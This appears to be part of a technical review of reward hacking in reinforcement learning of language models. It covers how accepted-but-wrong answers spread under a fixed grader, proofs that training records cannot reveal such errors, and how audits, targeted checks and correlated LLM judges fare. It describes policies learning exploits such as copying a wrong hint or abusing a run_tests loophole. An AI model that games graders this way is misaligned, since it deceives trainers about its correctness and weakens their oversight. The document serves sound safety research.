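The analysis assumes a fixed yes/no grader that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Each answer is therefore correct, wrong but accepted, or wrong and rejected. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

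### When accepted errors spread

Training can raise the acceptance rate by making correct answers more common, accepted errors more common, or both. Let C, E and R be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. If training follows the exact gradient of the acceptance rate, q grows whenever

(E − C)·(C − R) + q|E − C|² > 0

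The first term, leakage, is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It arises because accepted errors pull the update towards themselves in proportion to their share.

In the simplest case, the policy has one answer of each type, and each answer has its own parameter. The condition then holds exactly when the accepted error is already more likely than the correct answer.

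In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, leakage started at −1 and hack bias at 4q, so errors had to make up more than a quarter of accepted answers for their share to grow at first. When errors started at 10% of accepted answers, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. When the researchers changed only the rejected answers, so that leakage started at −3, correctness kept rising even when errors started at 30%.

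They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits. The grader checked only the last pair, and each prompt included a wrong answer that ended in the right pair as a hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO with 320 answers in total, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers to new problems, up from 69.5% before training, but only 2.2% were correct, down from 30.5%.

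### Two worlds with the same training record

Suppose a trainer has the full record of this run, including every prompt, answer, verdict and parameter update, but doesn't know what the task requires. The same record could come from a task where users need only the last two digits, so every accepted answer is correct, or from one where they need all twelve, so most accepted answers are wrong.

If the same training run takes place in both worlds, with the same starting model and random numbers, the policy writes the same first answer, the grader gives the same verdict and the algorithm makes the same update. The second answer is therefore the same, and so is every later one. The two records are identical, and three limits follow from this.

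1. Detection: an alarm that depends only on the record goes off in both worlds or in neither. It is either false in the first world or missing in the second. If the monitor uses random numbers, its chance of detecting errors equals its chance of a false alarm.
2. Identification: suppose the trainer knows that some accepted answers are wrong. Take a world with both correct answers and accepted errors, and swap the two labels on every accepted answer. The record stays the same, so a guess about any accepted answer is right in one world and wrong in the other. In at least one of them, the monitor is wrong with a probability of at least 50%.
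3. Selective control: the trainer wants to make accepted errors rarer without making correct answers rarer. But the correct answers of one world are the accepted errors of the swapped world, and any rule based on the record makes the same update in both. The same group of answers would have to become rarer in one world and not become rarer in the other.

Once the grader is fixed, the record contains zero bits of information about which accepted answers are correct, whether it holds ten replies or 5 million.

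The third limit also applies to penalties that use only the policy and the grader. For example, if a KL penalty keeps the policy within K nats of a reference model, the probability of accepted errors can still rise or fall by at most √(K/2), or 10 percentage points for K = 0.02.

The proofs assume the trainer knows nothing about correctness beyond the verdicts, so any accepted answer could be right or wrong. They rule out a guarantee that holds in every case consistent with the verdicts, but a monitor may still work in a particular case. Allowing the grader to reject some correct answers doesn't help, because it only adds possible cases.

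### Correcting the updates with audits

Auditing an accepted answer shows whether it is correct, which rules out every scenario where it has the other label. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate which change in the parameters would make accepted errors rarer. They remove the part of that change that would affect the acceptance rate, then add the rest to the normal update. Because this correction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, any reduction it makes in accepted errors is matched by an equal increase in accepted correct answers.

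Their theorem guarantees that errors become rarer and correct answers more common whenever the correction outweighs the grader's push towards errors. It assumes exact gradients and accurate audits of every accepted error the policy still makes. Random audits can replace full coverage on average if every accepted answer has a known chance of being selected. If that chance is 25%, each error found counts four times. A single batch may still push the policy in the wrong direction.

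The table shows results on new problems for the digit task, averaged over five runs for each kind of training.

| Training | Correct answers | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO without audits | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With audits of all accepted answers | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With audits of half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| With audits of a quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

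Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. Each audit gives at most one bit about correctness, so an average of at most 72 bits per run was enough to reverse the outcome. Leaving acceptance unchanged mainly made the correction faster. After five rounds of full auditing, correctness on a separate set of problems was 85.0% with acceptance left unchanged and 65.6% with the simpler correction, which ended just as high.

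These audits were unusually productive. At the start, 56% of accepted answers were errors, so more than half of the audits would have caught one. Most of the errors probably came from the same trick, copying the hint.

### How many audits it takes

If a share r of accepted answers are exploits, n random audits find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The same formula applies to a policy's random search, with queries in place of audits.

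| Share of accepted answers that are exploits | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Audits find an exploit most easily when the policy already uses it often, which is too late to prevent the damage. If audits of 299 randomly chosen accepted answers find no exploits, the trainer can be 95% confident that exploits make up less than 1% of accepted answers.

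Finding one exploit is much easier than finding every type. Suppose ten types each make up 0.5% of accepted answers. Together they make up 5%, so auditing 59 accepted answers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one exploit, but on average reveals only two or three of the ten types. A 95% chance of seeing all ten takes about 1,050 audits. The missed types can matter. In two of Lyu and colleagues' runs, another pattern soon took hold after they blocked the dominant one.

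The calculation also assumes that audits are accurate. If an auditor wrongly flags 2% of correct answers, 59 audits produce about one false alarm on average even if there are no exploits.

The results also go out of date as the policy changes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a judge's error rates can depend on the material it reads, so a rate measured on one agent may not hold for another. The paper recommends auditing a random sample drawn with known probabilities and tracking the result with a confidence sequence, a type of interval that remains valid however often the trainer checks it. It does not test this procedure on real agents.

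### Which answers to audit

Random audits are good for estimating how common exploits are, but they may be an inefficient way to stop them. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues trained policies with GRPO and used a stricter checker on only some of the passing answers. One set of tasks was programming problems with the run_tests loophole that Deng and colleagues studied. For these problems, the stricter checker ran the real tests. At the start, about a quarter of the answers were exploits.

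The method first audits the groups with the fewest passing answers. GRPO rewards a pass most strongly in those groups, so reversing the reward for an exploit there has the largest effect per audit.

The size of the penalty for a caught exploit also matters. If all the passing answers in a group are exploits and the trainer marks them as failures, every answer has the same score and the group produces no update. Li and colleagues instead scored a caught exploit as far below a failure as a pass is above it. On the programming problems, a pass earned 3.5, a failure 0.5 and a caught exploit −2.5. In a group whose passes are all exploits, this exactly reverses the update that would have occurred if the exploits had not been caught.

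With a budget of one third of the passing answers, targeted audits almost eliminated exploits within about ten steps in all three runs. With the same penalty and budget rule, auditing groups in random order left 36% to 52% of answers as exploits in the last ten of 40 steps, and auditing individual answers at random left 46% to 56%. The targeted audits also needed about half as many checks, because fewer answers passed as the exploits disappeared.

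On *Countdown-Code*, Li and colleagues tested a method that audits answers at random and enlarges each penalty to make up for the answers it skips. It also suppressed exploits, but accuracy on new problems ended 6.1 to 11.8 points lower than with targeted audits. Under this method, a caught exploit got −5.94, compared with 0.2 for a failure. One such penalty lowers the group's average so much that most of the other answers, including unaudited exploits, count as above average.

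All these results depend on the stricter checker being reliable. If it has a flaw, the policy can still learn to exploit it.

### Weak evidence on rare cases

Even feedback that contains information about correctness may reveal it slowly. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) compares two worlds whose true rewards differ only on a rare set of cases, a share α of the total. A learner can ask which of two actions is better. On ordinary cases, each action wins with probability 1/2. On the rare ones, one action wins with probability 1/2 + ε.

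Let γ be the average loss from using the best policy for the wrong world. The theorem states that after n randomly drawn cases, any learner still falls short of the best policy in at least one world by an average of at least

(γ/4)·e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε·artanh(2ε)

For this bound to fall to γ/40 with α = 1% and ε = 0.1, the learner needs about 2,800 cases.

Gaikwad also shows how much it helps to know which cases are rare. With the same numbers, about 185 comparisons on those cases are enough to bring the average loss down to γ/40. Finding 185 rare cases by random sampling takes about 18,500 draws, but the learner needs no feedback on the others.

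However, Gaikwad defines the bias relative to the truly better action and reverses it between the worlds, so if the better action also changes from A to B, the replies are identical in both worlds. Replies that favour A 60% of the time could mean that A is better and the feedback is slightly reliable, or that B is better and the feedback is misleading. No number of queries would then be enough to tell the worlds apart, as in Moya and colleagues' proof. The numbers above hold only if the replies favour A in one world and B in the other, so that they are weak but real evidence. Gaikwad's paper also offers no experimental support, because it is a working draft with placeholders for its figures.

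### How many bits a safe reward needs

A trainer could also try to specify the true goal well enough in advance that no harmful exploit remains. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how many bits this takes. In their model, a designer sends a message about the true reward, and an agent uses it to build a proxy reward. The agent knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. If the resulting average true reward is to be at least V, the proxy must contain at least

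D(V, v)/a

bits about the true reward. Here v is roughly the true reward that results from optimising an unrelated goal (its average plus half its standard deviation). D(V, v) is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that does so with probability v. The number a is the largest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face.

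The division by a accounts for the alternatives the designer needs when the agent can't reach a particular outcome. If the agent can reach a given outcome in only one environment in a million, the designer has to identify about a million good outcomes.

The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on outcomes and that the designer fixes the proxy in advance. It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution and do not depend on which outcomes are attainable. Learning that one outcome is bad therefore reveals nothing about similar ones. A second theorem lets the agent generalise within known groups of outcomes that share a reward, but not between groups. The bound keeps its form, but *a* now refers to groups.

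The size of the bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With V = 0.5, v = 0.001 and a = one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers for a capable coding agent that runs a company's software. They suggest that describing one outcome, with all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes. Their figures are illustrative, not estimated from data.

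A weaker optimiser can do well with much less information. A third theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and starts from the policies that look best without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. If some of these policies are sometimes better than others, then for any positive number of bits, however small, there is a proxy with that much information that improves on them when the agent optimises it gently enough. This resembles the rise in true quality at moderate n in best-of-n selection. The theorems also don't cover designers who keep giving feedback while the agent works, which Marklund and colleagues consider a promising solution.

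### What trainers know besides the verdicts

In practice, trainers can also read the policy's answers, compare several graders and run stricter checks. Each of these can overcome Moya and colleagues' limits by ruling out some of the possible worlds.

The answers are already in the training record, so reading them helps only because the reader knows the task. Someone who knows that a lone opening brace cannot solve a mathematics problem can tell that the grader was wrong to accept it. Reading can take little effort if many exploits look alike. Moya and colleagues describe a method called Grift, which groups answers by their effect on the policy's parameters and has someone label each group after looking at a few examples. Reading works less well for errors that look like good work. For example, one of the GPU programs in Gallego's study failed because a single constant was slightly wrong.

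A second grader helps when it disagrees with the first, because at least one of them must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since graders often make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges, built from five open-weight models with two prompts each, on choosing the better of two answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.206. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, the ten judges provided as much information as about 3.5 independent ones (10/(1 + 9 × 0.206)).

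More accurate judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples, so comparing graders still requires knowing some of the right answers from another source. Their study used ordinary pairs of answers, and judges may agree even more often on exploits that a policy has learned by training against a similar judge.

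If a stricter checker accepts all correct answers, the trainer knows that any answer it rejects is wrong. Hidden tests, for example, can expose errors in a program that passed the visible tests. But the two-worlds argument applies again to any answer that passes both checkers. Ray had generated the wrong tool calls himself, which is the only reason he could count the ones his partly repaired checker still accepted.
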